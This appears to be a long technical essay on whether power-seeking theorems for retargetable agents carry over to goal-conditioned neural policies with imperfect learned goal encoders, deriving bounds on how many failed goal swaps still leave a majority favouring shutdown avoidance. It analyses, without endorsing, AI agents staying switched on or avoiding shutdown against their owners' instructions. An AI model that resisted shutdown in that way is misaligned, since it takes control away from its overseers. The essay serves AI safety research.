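# Approximate retargetability: do power-seeking theorems hold for neural policies with learned goal encoders?

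## What is a retargetable agent, and what is a goal encoder?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what an agent will tend to do across a wide range of possible goals. AI safety researchers developed them to make precise an older, informal argument called instrumental convergence. The argument is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal, so capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012.

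An agent is retargetable if changing its goal redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. The first power-seeking theorem to count goals in the way described below covered only agents that choose perfectly. A later theorem replaced this requirement with a weaker one, that the agent be retargetable. Neural networks that accept a goal as an input look like natural candidates, since the goal input is meant to redirect them. But such a network usually receives its goal through a learned component, the goal encoder, and learned components make mistakes. Whether the later theorem holds for such a network depends on how the theorem counts goals and how the network takes them in.

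### States, rewards and power

The theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent starts in a state s, a full description of its situation, and takes an action a, which leads to a new state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 now. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy from state s is the expected total discounted reward from following it starting in s, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

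Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that reached its conference version in 2021, used these pieces to define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Draw many reward functions at random, work out the best achievable value V*(s) under each, and average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, then has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or step to one neighbour and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. One action seeks power relative to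 another when it leads to states with more power.

The informal claim is that most goals favour keeping options open, but "most" needs a definition because there are infinitely many reward functions. Turner and colleagues defined it by counting within the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all versions made by shuffling which state gets which reward. They proved that when the larger of two sets of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one (and the environment meets some conditions on what the agent can reach), at least as many reward functions in any orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

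They illustrated this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the maze and ghosts but removes the score. In the position they drew, moving left leads to immediate death and a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by staying alive, even though most of those reward functions are very different from the real score.

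This result covered only optimal policies, and no trained system of any complexity is optimal. It also left open how large a majority of reward functions would favor power-seeking. The paper's closing discussion includes the question of whether an environment with a million suitable ways of swapping rewards gives a stronger tendency than one with a single way.

### Pac-Man with three endings

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dealt with both gaps. Its first example is a simplified Pac-Man game, small enough to check by hand, that ends when Pac-Man dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Set A contains only the ghost ending, and set B contains the two fruit endings. A goal assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in some order, and Pac-Man goes for the ending worth 10.

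| Goal | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chosen ending | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | A |
| u, ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | B |
| u, ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | B |
| u′ | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | A |
| u′, ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | B |
| u′, ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | B |

These six rows are the whole orbit of u, since three numbers have six orderings. Two rows send Pac-Man to the ghost and four keep him alive. Each of the two ghost rows has two goal swaps that redirect it to a fruit, and the four resulting goals are all different. Goals favouring B must therefore outnumber those favouring A by at least two to one, and this bound doesn't depend on the particular numbers 10, 5 and 0. Turner and Tadepalli proved the general version: if n distinct goal swaps redirect every A-favouring goal to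 B, then B-favouring goals outnumber A-favouring ones by at least n to one. When the agent decides by the reward of outcomes, their rule of thumb is that a proportionally larger B gives a proportionally larger n. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that contains both results as successive chapters, concludes that the more power is at stake, the greater the share of settings that lead to power-seeking.

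The pattern in the table does not depend on Pac-Man being good at maximising utility. An agent that always chose the ending with the lowest utility would also eat fruit in four rows out of six. Turner and Tadepalli also describe an agent that ignores its utilities and picks an ending at random. It ends up in B two times in three under every goal, and the condition holds trivially because there is no A-favouring goal to redirect. Another agent that meets the condition takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting, and chooses death if the number is 1 and life otherwise. The agent they call stubborn fails the condition because it chooses the ghost whatever its setting. No swap changes its choice, so the theorem does not apply to it.

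From here on, A and B are sets of endings, because only a count of endings has anything to do with power. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the other four are fatal. If we count first moves, the four fatal ones form the larger set, so an agent that can be redirected among moves will tend to die. If we count the endings the agent can bring about, the larger set lies beyond the ladder, so the agent will tend to live.

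### From many training runs to one network

In the 2022 paper, a training process takes a goal, in the form of a reward function, and produces a policy. Retargetability, as the paper uses the term, is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy. On this reading, the six rows of the table are six separate training runs, one for each assignment of utilities.

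Turner and Tadepalli note a weakness in this reading in a footnote. Reward changes a network's weights during training, but that doesn't guarantee that the trained network pursues reward in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) worked on this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assumed that the trained agent ends up with some goal from the set consistent with its training rewards, and proved under further simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new setting.

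A goal-conditioned policy offers another way to change the goal. It is a single network that takes both the state and the goal as input. In the standard set-up, as *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes it, each goal g has its own reward function, training covers many goals, and the goal stays fixed during an episode. The six rows of the Pac-Man table then become six inputs to one network with fixed weights. The goal can replace the training reward as the theorem's parameter, because the proof requires a parameter whose values can be permuted and a rule that returns the probabilities of A and B at each value. The rule is then how often the network ends up in A or in B when given goal g.

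Applying the theorems to a goal-conditioned network also weakens one objection to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the permutations "motivationally inert". His example is an agent choosing among eight states, which values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. It will shut itself down, and we learn little about its behaviour from the fact that it would have gone elsewhere if the same values had been assigned to different states. This seems to me a fair complaint about an agent with one fixed goal, because the permuted goals belong to agents that nobody has built. With a goal-conditioned network, the permuted goals are inputs that a user can type in, so the orbit describes how one real system behaves under different instructions. It does not show how often users would give each instruction.

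### The goal encoder

Raw goals, which can be as different as a photograph of a tidy table and a list of joint angles for a robot arm, are awkward to feed to a policy. The network therefore first passes the goal g through a goal encoder e, a learned function that turns g into a vector of numbers called the goal code, e(g). The policy π(a | s, e(g)) then chooses an action a based on the state s and the goal code.

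The separation goes back to universal value function approximators, which Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015 to estimate values for many goals at once. In the version that *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes, one learned function embeds the state and action, a second embeds the goal, and a third combines the two embeddings into an estimate of value. *DAGR* (2026) describes an equivalent arrangement in current systems that learn from a fixed dataset. The state and goal encoders are trained separately, and their outputs are combined only in the last part of the network, so a given goal has the same code in every state. Some newer designs, including *DAGR*, let the code vary with the state. Designs also differ in whether the encoder learns alongside the policy, as in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026),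 or comes from a separately trained estimate of value.

The policy π(a | s, e(g)) gets information about the goal only through the code e(g). This matters for the theorem because the policy behaves identically under any two goals that produce the same code. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires the code to carry enough information to represent an optimal policy for the goal, a property it calls sufficiency. An encoder trained on finite data may not meet this requirement. It also isn't clear how much a better code helps because, according to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), earlier comparisons changed the training procedure and the code together, so they can't separate the two effects.

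### A hundred goals

The simplest goals have the form "reach this state". The reward function for such a goal is 1 in the target state and 0 everywhere else. Shuffling the rewards moves the 1 to another state, which gives another goal of the same form. The orbit of one target-state goal is therefore the set of all target-state goals, as Turner and colleagues note.

Using target states as goals makes the theorem simpler. A reward function with a different number for each of 100 states has 100! shuffled versions, about 10 to the power 158, and hardly any of them are goals a person would think of setting. With target states there are only 100 goals, all easy to describe, and the theorem becomes a count of goals.

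A hypothetical delivery robot has 100 target states. In ten of them, it sits switched off at one of ten docks. The other 90 are deliveries it can complete only if it stays on. An ideal policy that reaches whatever target it receives will accept being switched off (A) for ten goals and stay on (B) for the other 90, nine times as many.

The goal swaps also give a multiplicity n of 9. We can number the dock goals 1 to 10, split the 90 delivery goals into nine batches of ten, and number the goals in each batch the same way. The first swap exchanges each dock goal with the delivery goal of the same number in batch one, the second does the same with batch two, and so on. The nine swaps send each dock goal to nine different delivery goals, and no two dock goals to the same one, so together they cover all 90.

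The example is useful because one could try every redirection behind the count on a trained network, by replacing a dock goal with a delivery goal and watching where the robot goes. The count itself needs no theorem, since 90 is nine times ten. Going from "90 of the 100 goals" to "a 90% chance" requires the further assumption that each goal is equally likely. Tarsney makes this sort of assumption explicit when he models ignorance about an agent's goals: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as any of its permutations.

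The ideal policy passes all 90 of these trials, but a trained robot may fail some. Its encoder might give delivery 37 nearly the same code as dock 4, and the robot would then switch itself off when someone asked for a parcel. The nine-to-one count assumes that redirection works for every goal, so we still need to work out what follows if it works for many goals but not all.

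## What does the theorem require of every goal swap?

We got the delivery robot's nine-to-one count by assuming that all 90 redirections work. To work out how much a failure weakens this result, we need to know exactly which swaps the theorem requires to work, on which goals, and what counts as working.

Let p(A | g) be the probability that the agent ends up in A when its goal is g, and define p(B | g) likewise for B. The margin of a goal is p(B | g) − p(A | g). A goal favours B if its margin is positive and favours A if its margin is negative. A margin of zero is a tie. A goal swap φ turns the goal g into another goal, φ·g. The set Θ contains every goal the agent can receive, and an orbit includes only the shuffled goals that lie in Θ. Within an orbit, O_A is the set of goals that favour A, and O_B is the set of goals that favour B.

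### One swap, then n swaps

The conclusion that Turner and Tadepalli want is a majority of a stated size (their Definition 3.2). B has an n-majority if, in every orbit,

|O_B| ≥ n × |O_A|

where the bars mean "the number of goals in". The inequality has to hold orbit by orbit, so a surplus of B-favouring goals in one orbit can't make up for a shortfall in another. Ties count on neither side.

The simplest way to get a majority uses one swap (Definition 3.3). An agent is simply retargetable from A to B if a single swap φ turns every A-favouring goal in Θ into a B-favouring goal. There are then at least as many B-favouring goals as A-favouring ones, which is the case n = 1. This version assumes that shuffling a goal in Θ always gives another goal in Θ.

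Larger majorities need more swaps (Definition 3.5). For each orbit, there must be n swaps, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions for every goal g in O_A:

1. Each swap flips the choice: p(A | φᵢ·g) < p(B | φᵢ·g).
2. Each swapped goal is still an allowed input: φᵢ·g is in Θ.
3. Different swaps never produce the same goal: if i ≠ j, then φᵢ·g ≠ φⱼ·g′ for every g′ in O_A.

Theorem 3.6 states that any agent meeting these conditions has an n-majority for B.

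The theorem requires us to fix the swaps first, and each swap must then redirect every A-favouring goal in the orbit. It isn't enough for each A-favouring goal to have its own swap that redirects it. Suppose a robot has ten docks and only one delivery. Each dock goal can be redirected by exchanging that dock with the delivery, but this takes ten different swaps that all lead to the same delivery goal. Dock goals still outnumber delivery goals ten to one. No single swap could redirect all ten dock goals, because a permutation sends them to ten different goals and there is only one delivery goal.

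### The counting proof, line by line

Write φᵢ·O_A for the set of goals we get by applying φᵢ to every goal in O_A. The whole proof is three lines:

|O_B| ≥ |φ₁·O_A ∪ φ₂·O_A ∪ … ∪ φₙ·O_A|

= |φ₁·O_A| + |φ₂·O_A| + … + |φₙ·O_A|

= n × |O_A|

The inequality at the top holds because every swapped goal favours B (the flip condition) and belongs to the orbit (the allowed-input condition). O_B therefore contains all n sets of swapped goals, so it is at least as large as their union. (The published appendix has an extra φᵢ on both sides of this step, which changes nothing.) The size of the union equals the sum of the sets' sizes only if the sets don't overlap, which the distinctness condition guarantees. The last line holds because a permutation is reversible and so never maps two goals to the same goal. Each φᵢ·O_A therefore has as many members as O_A. For the robot, with ten dock goals and nine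 swaps, the lower bound on the size of O_B is 90.

The ratio no longer holds without the distinctness condition. Turner and Tadepalli show this with a small artificial rule that again uses the Pac-Man endings. Each goal now assigns the values 1, 2 and 3 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in some order. The rule makes the agent favour the ghost under the three goals in the left-hand column and a fruit under the other three.

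| Goal favouring the ghost (ghost, cherry, apple) | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 1) |
| (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 3) |

Both swaps flip the choice to fruit for all three ghost goals, but the six flips produce only three distinct fruit goals, each twice. The count is therefore three fruit goals to three ghost goals, not a two-to-one majority for fruit.

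The allowed-input condition matters whenever the agent accepts only some goals. Suppose the robot's interface lists 50 of the 90 deliveries. Nobody can enter the goals produced by swaps into the other 40, so n falls from 9 to 5.

Krakovna and Kramar check all three conditions for their trained agent, where Θ contains only the reward functions consistent with training. They assume that the new situation, in which the agent can shut down or carry on, is cut off from every state the agent saw in training. Each swap exchanges the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can reach and keep returning to. This changes only the rewards of states the agent didn't see in training, so the new goal is still in Θ.

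The flip works because, in the model, the agent collects the shutdown reward once and the other reward repeatedly. Let V be the expected number of visits to the other state, with later visits discounted by γ, and suppose V is above 1. Call the shutdown reward r and the other reward r′, neither of them negative. If shutting down was the best choice, r was at least V times r′, and so larger than r′. After the swap, carrying on is worth at least V times r, while shutting down is worth only r′, which is smaller. The swapped goals are also distinct, because r was larger than the reward of any state with V above 1, and each swap moves r to a different one of those states. The multiplicity n is the number of these states, and it grows as γ approaches 1. For example, a state that the agent reaches on its second step and can revisit every tenth step is included once γ is above about 0.84.

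### What an n-majority amounts to

Turner and Tadepalli also turn the ratio into a share (Lemma B.3). Among the goals that don't produce a tie, at least n/(n + 1) favour B. Counting the ties on B's side can only raise that share, so in every orbit at least n/(n + 1) of the goals make B at least as likely as A. The guaranteed share is a half for one swap, two thirds for Pac-Man's two and 90% for the robot's nine. Because ties count, an agent that gave A and B equal chances under every goal would satisfy the lemma even though no goal favoured B. Some decision rules, including satisficing, produce many ties.

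The theorem gives the share of goals for which the agent favours B, which doesn't limit how often the agent ends up in A. A margin of 0.02 satisfies the flip condition as well as a margin of 1 does. Suppose the robot always docks when told to dock, but when told to deliver it stays on only 51% of the time and otherwise drives to a dock and switches off. It favours B for 90 goals out of 100, as the theorem guarantees. But if someone picks its goals at random, it will end up switched off in about 54% of runs (0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 1).

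### Equivariance is more than the theorem needs

It is tempting to read the theorem as a claim about symmetry, on which the agent has to treat all outcomes alike. The name for this property is equivariance: relabelling the outcomes and the goal in the same way leaves the probabilities unchanged. In symbols, for every set of outcomes X, every goal g and every swap φ in use,

p(φ·X | φ·g) = p(X | g)

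The theorem doesn't require the robot to be equivariant, which would mean being exactly as reliable on delivery 80 as on delivery 2 or dock 4. No trained network will be that consistent. A robot that completes nearby deliveries 99% of the time and distant ones 70% of the time is not equivariant, yet it passes every flip. It passes even if all its failures leave it switched off at a dock, since 70% is more than 30%. It doesn't even need to reach the right address. If someone asks for delivery 37 and the robot goes to delivery 12, it has still ended up in B.

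Equivariance is one way of making sure that the flips work. Suppose φ carries A onto part of B (so that B contains a relabelled copy of A), and suppose that applying φ twice puts everything back. If g favours A, then

p(B | φ·g) ≥ p(φ·A | φ·g) = p(A | g) > p(B | g) ≥ p(φ·A | g) = p(A | φ·g)

Both "≥" signs hold because B contains φ·A, and the agent is at least as likely to land in a set as in any part of it. Both equalities follow from equivariance. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that g favours A. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that φ·g favours B.

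Some decision rules are equivariant by construction. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule expected-utility-determined if its probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities and the number of options. An option's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. Shuffling the list of probabilities and the list of utilities in the same way doesn't change that sum, so relabelling the outcomes doesn't affect a rule that uses only these sums. They prove in Theorem A.13 that every such rule gives B an n-majority if B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full set of available options unchanged.

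Lemma B.9, another result in the appendix, replaces the equality with the one-sided inequality p(X | g) ≤ p(φ·X | φ·g), but I don't think this makes the requirement looser. The lemma assumes the inequality at every goal, and each swap undoes itself, so we can apply the inequality again, starting from φ·X and φ·g, to get p(φ·X | φ·g) ≤ p(X | g). Together, the two inequalities force equality, at least for A and its copies.

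The theorem's slack is in the flip condition, which applies only to A-favouring goals and only to the n chosen swaps. Lemma B.1 adds further slack, since a rule with an n-majority for B keeps it when p(B | g) is raised or p(A | g) is lowered at any number of goals. This is because every goal that favoured B still does, and no new goal starts to favour A.

Errors in B's direction therefore don't undermine the theorem. If the robot stays on when told to go to dock 4, the count moves from 90 against 10 to 91 against 9, which makes the theorem's conclusion more secure. Such errors can still harm the owner, since a robot that stays on when told to switch off is just what people who worry about power-seeking have in mind. Errors in A's direction are a problem for the theorem, which as stated allows no failed flips.

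### Decision rules that qualify, and why a network may not

Turner and Tadepalli apply Theorem A.13 to a varied set of decision rules. An optimal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, and an anti-optimal agent picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(utility/temperature). A satisficing agent picks at random among the options above a threshold, and a quantilizing agent picks at random from the top fraction of options. Another agent draws a few options at random and takes the best of them.

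This table applies these rules to the first Pac-Man example, where the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. It gives the probability that Pac-Man ends up with a fruit. Each column covers two of the six goals.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 |
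| Best of two random draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Satisficing, threshold 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizing, top half | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

In every row, one column is below a half and two are above it, so four of the six goals favour fruit. The agent that takes the better of two random draws finds the most valuable ending only five times in nine, but it still has the full two-to-one majority.

The quantilizing result on this list covers only a uniform starting distribution, in which every option is equally likely before the agent considers utilities. This restriction suggests why a neural network may not belong on the list. Suppose the starting distribution gives the ghost 80% and each fruit 10%, and the agent samples from the top half of this distribution by utility. It then picks a fruit with probability 0 when the ghost is worth 10, 0.2 when the ghost is worth 5 and 0.4 when the ghost is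 worth 0. The agent picks fruit more often as the ghost's utility falls, but it still favours the ghost under all six goals, so no swap makes it favour the fruits. Its behaviour depends on which ending has the utility as well as on how much utility that ending has. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to starting distributions that give every option in B at least as much weight as any option in A.

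A trained network has more in common with this lopsided quantilizer than with the rules in the table. Its inputs identify the outcomes, because the goal code for delivery 37 is a particular vector and the state contains a particular map. An ordinary architecture doesn't force the network to handle delivery 37 as it handles dock 4. If most of its training runs ended at a dock, or if some addresses are hard to tell apart, its behaviour can vary from goal to goal even though the goals all have the same form. A rule that depended only on expected utilities would not be affected by such differences. We therefore can't use Theorem A.13 for the network and have to check the flips themselves.

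A system that learns can meet this requirement. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner with five possible actions, one in A and four in B. Over a number of trials, it mostly repeats the action that looks best and sometimes explores, then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. It settles on the right action if it has tried every action at least once, and the probability that it has done so approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of trials grows. They show that this learner is retargetable with n = 4. Such a learner could discover some actions somewhat faster than others and still meet the requirement, because a small difference in reliability doesn't reverse a choice.

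### When the environment lacks the symmetry

A swap can also fail for a perfect maximiser, if B doesn't contain copies of A. Under Turner and Tadepalli's Definition A.7, B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps, each its own inverse, such that φᵢ carries A onto a subset Bᵢ of B and leaves all the other copies unchanged. For the robot, the copies are the nine batches of deliveries. Leaving the other copies unchanged ensures the distinctness condition for an equivariant rule. The definition counts only whole copies, so a robot with ten docks and 99 deliveries would still have n = 9, although the true ratio is 9.9. A looser definition (B.8) lets each copy sit inside a larger piece of B, which helps when B offers everything A does and more.

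Turner and colleagues first used the idea for rooms in a small maze. From a certain state in the left room, the agent can, in the long run, either stay there or keep alternating between that state and its neighbour. From the matching state in the right room, it has both of these options and a third, which is to move to the neighbour and stay there. Relabelling the two left-hand states as the two right-hand ones turns every option on the left into an option on the right, so the right room's options include a copy of the left room's. The reverse doesn't hold, because the third option on the right has no counterpart on the left.

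Having more options isn't enough. Suppose Pac-Man has two safe routes, one leading to the cherry with probability 0.7 and the apple with probability 0.3, and the other with the odds reversed. He can still choose certain death by ghost. B now has two options to A's one, but neither is a relabelled copy of A's certain outcome. Let the three endings be worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order. A perfect maximiser chooses the ghost when it is worth 9, because the best gamble is then worth only 7 (0.7 × 10), and also when it is worth 10. It therefore chooses A under four of the six possible goals, although B is the larger set.

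Whether B contains copies can depend on how we model shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the shutdown reward once. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a state the agent stays in for ever, collecting its reward at every step. Under the second convention, suppose a shutdown state has a reward of 1, another state that the agent can visit only every tenth step has a reward of 0.9, and all other rewards are zero. The agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown gives 0.9 at every step and the other state gives 1 at every tenth step, so the agent still shuts down.

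In an environment small enough to compute an optimal policy, one can tell the two kinds of failure apart by giving that policy the same swapped goal. If the optimal policy also goes to A, the environment lacks the symmetry and no amount of training would produce the flip. If the optimal policy goes to B while the network goes to A, the asymmetry is in the network.

Thorstad uses the dependence on structure as an objection. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem for optimal policies then implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender of the theorems can accept this, in which case designers could make agents safe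 by offering them a Dreamland. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same and value them alike. But the defender would then have to stop counting states as separate goals, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

I think the objection has less force against a goal-conditioned policy, because Θ is the list of goals the interface accepts. Extra states change the count only if someone can enter them as targets. The count still depends on how the designers drew up the list. If they merged the 90 delivery addresses into nine districts, the ten dock goals would outnumber the nine delivery goals, and the majority would favour switching off.

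## How many failed goal swaps can the result tolerate?

As stated, Theorem 3.6 doesn't apply to a robot that fails even one redirection in ninety. No approximate version appears to have been published. In the closest later extension, Krakovna and Kramar check that the same three conditions hold exactly. Turner and Tadepalli offer an unproved conjecture about procedures that approach a retargetable one over time. The bounds below are therefore new derivations, and most need only a small change to the three-line counting proof.

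### Counting the swaps that still work

Each A-favouring goal has n required swaps, so an orbit has n × |O_A| required redirections in all. Let δ be the share of these that fail, either because the swapped goal doesn't favour B or because it isn't an allowed input. Suppose the successful redirections all lead to different goals. Then

|O_B| ≥ (1 − δ) × n × |O_A|

This holds because (1 − δ) × n × |O_A| redirections succeed and each leads to a different goal in O_B, so O_B has at least that many members. Setting δ = 0 gives the original theorem.

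There are thus at least as many B-favouring goals as A-favouring ones whenever (1 − δ) × n is at least 1, so δ can be as high as 1 − 1/n. None of the redirections can fail at n = 1, but half can at n = 2, three quarters at n = 4, and about 89% at the robot's n = 9.

If up to m successful redirections lead to the same goal, each member of O_B accounts for at most m of them, so we divide the bound by m. At worst, m equals n, because a single permutation never sends two goals to the same one. In the artificial Pac-Man rule where two swaps produced each fruit goal twice, n and m are both 2 and no swap fails, so the bound is one to one. This matches the actual count of three against three.

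Testers can easily underestimate δ. Suppose that on nine of its 90 delivery goals, the robot drives to a dock and switches off instead of delivering. A tester who starts from the ten dock goals and tries all nine swaps on each will see 9 failures in 90. Putting 10% into the formula gives a ratio of 8.1 to one, but the true ratio is 81 goals to 19, or 4.3 to one.

The formula is correct, but O_A contains every goal that the network sends to A, including the nine deliveries that it should have sent to B. Each of these deliveries has nine required swaps, all of which fail. One exchanges the delivery with a dock goal, which the robot also takes to a dock, and the other eight leave the delivery unchanged. In total, 90 of 171 required redirections fail, so δ is 53%, and (1 − 0.53) × 9 gives the correct 4.3.

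B loses its lead once the robot fails 40 deliveries, which leaves 50 goals favouring each side. The failure rate at that point varies greatly with what we divide the 40 by, so the table gives the break-even point in three forms. It covers any agent that, like the robot, should have exactly n B-favouring goals for every A-favouring one, and it assumes that every failure sends the agent to A.

| n | Failed swaps, over all goals the network sends to A | Failed swaps, over goals that should lead to A | Wrongly handled goals, over the whole orbit |
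|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 75% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 9 | 89% | 44% | 40% |

The first column is 1 − 1/n, the second is half of that, and the third is (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)). The second column applies to a tester who tries swaps only on the dock goals. Failures that end in a tie do less damage, because the goal leaves O_B without joining O_A. If failed deliveries left the robot equally likely to dock or stay on, it could fail 80 of the 90 before the two counts were equal.

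The nine-to-one ratio is much more fragile than the majority. A single failed swap reduces it to 8.1 to one, five reduce it to 5.7, and twenty reduce it to 2.3. The size of the ratio matters when the theorem is used in an argument about risk. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, which a lead of 51 goals to 49 wouldn't provide.

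The robot with nine failures satisfies the theorem exactly, with n = 4, if we choose different swaps. Definition 3.5 lets us choose them separately for each orbit, so we can replace the original nine with four that send the 19 A-favouring goals to four separate batches of 19 working deliveries. This is always possible with target-state goals, since a permutation can send any set of goals to any other set of the same size. But we have to know which deliveries fail to choose these swaps, and by then we already know the count.

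The bound allows no failures at n = 1, partly because n counts only whole copies. A robot with ten docks and 15 deliveries has n = 1, but B would still lead by 13 to 12 after two failures. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a version for optimal policies that allows fractions, which would give 3/2 in this case.

This all applies within a single orbit. The robot has only one, but an agent that accepts general reward functions has many, and every swap could fail in a few of them even if the average failure rate is low. The average limits how many such orbits there can be. If δ averages 10% across orbits and n = 4, then at most 13% of orbits can have a failure rate of 75% or more, because a larger share would push the average above 10%.

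### When the probabilities are slightly off

A failure rate measures only whether each swap works. We can also compare the network's probabilities with those of an ideal rule that has an exact n-majority. Let ε be the largest difference, over all goals, between the network's probability and the ideal rule's for either A or B. In the worst case, the network's probability is ε too low for B and ε too high for A, so a goal's margin can be off by at most 2ε.

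A goal with an ideal margin above 2ε therefore still favours B. Only goals with ideal margins within 2ε of zero can change sides. Let μ be the share of the orbit made up of such goals, and suppose the ideal rule has no ties. At least n/(n + 1) of the orbit then favours B under the ideal rule. If every one of the close goals moved from B to A, the network would have

share favouring B ≥ n/(n + 1) − μ

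share favouring A ≤ 1/(n + 1) + μ

The first is larger than the second when μ is below (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)). This limit is 1/6 at n = 2 and 0.3 at n = 4, matching the last column of the table.

We can tighten this a little by including in μ only the close goals that favour B under the ideal rule, since those that favour A can only change in B's favour. B also keeps its majority if more than half the goals in the orbit have an ideal margin above 2ε. This test is simpler and works even if the ideal rule has ties.

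The Pac-Man agent that draws two endings at random and keeps the better one has a margin in favour of fruit of −1/9 when the ghost is worth 10, 1/3 when it is worth 5, and 7/9 when it is worth 0. The four goals that favour fruit are sure to keep doing so while ε is below 1/6. Above that, the two goals with a margin of 1/3 can switch to the ghost, so the count could go from four for fruit and two for the ghost to the reverse. A perfect maximiser has margins of 1 and −1, so an imitation of it favours the same outcome under every goal for any ε below 1/2.

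We can use this to check the claim that a learner with five actions is retargetable with n = 4. Turner and Tadepalli give the learner 100 trials. If it explores at a rate x, the probability that it misses a single best action is at most (1 − x/4)^100, which their proof treats as roughly zero. This bound is about 8% at x = 10%, but 78% at x = 1%. It only guarantees a probability below a half if the exploration rate is above about 2.8%.

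The trouble with ε is that it is a maximum. A robot that always docks on delivery 37 and handles every other goal perfectly has ε = 1, although one failure in 90 deliveries makes little difference to the count. The average error is more informative. Write ε̄ for the average over the orbit, taking the larger of the two errors (in A's probability and in B's) at each goal. Suppose every goal that should favour B has an ideal margin of at least κ. To stop favouring B, such a goal needs a margin error of at least κ. The average margin error is at most 2ε̄, so this can happen for at most a share 2ε̄/κ of the orbit. With no ties, B keeps its majority if

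2ε̄/κ < (n − 1)/(2(n + 1))

For ideal margins of 1, the average error must be below 0.083 at n = 2, 0.15 at n = 4 and 0.2 at n = 9. The limit never exceeds 0.25, however large n is.

For a sense of scale, *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) includes an experiment on a simpler kind of symmetry. Models learned to answer a yes-or-no question about a list of numbers whose order didn't affect the right answer. A model without built-in symmetry still changed its predictions when the order changed. The distance between its predicted probabilities and their average over shuffles was 0.024 for lists of eight numbers with 100,000 training examples. For lists of 32 numbers, it was 0.151 with 100,000 examples and 0.277 with 1,000.

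If a goal-conditioned network had average errors of those sizes and ideal margins of 1, the first would be harmless at n = 2 or above, the second would be slightly too large for n = 4, and the third would be too large for any n. The comparison is loose because these models had no goals and chose no outcomes. The experiment also measured distance from the model's own average, so a network that always docks would have zero error.

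### Ties are the weak point

The limit on μ assumed that the ideal rule has no ties. Without that assumption, even an arbitrarily small error can change a count completely. Turner and Tadepalli's table for a satisficing Pac-Man agent provides an example. The three endings are again worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those worth at least 3.

| | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
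|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fruit, exact satisficer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of fruit, slight bias to the ghost | 0.499 | 0.499 | 1 |
| Probability of fruit, slight bias to the fruits | 0.501 | 0.501 | 1 |

Each column covers two of the six goals. For the exact satisficer, fruit wins two goals, the ghost wins none and four are ties. (According to the table's caption, fruit wins two thirds of the columns, but this is true only of the other agents in the table.) Because the ghost wins no goals, the result satisfies the definition of an n-majority for every n, which is the strongest result the theorem can give.

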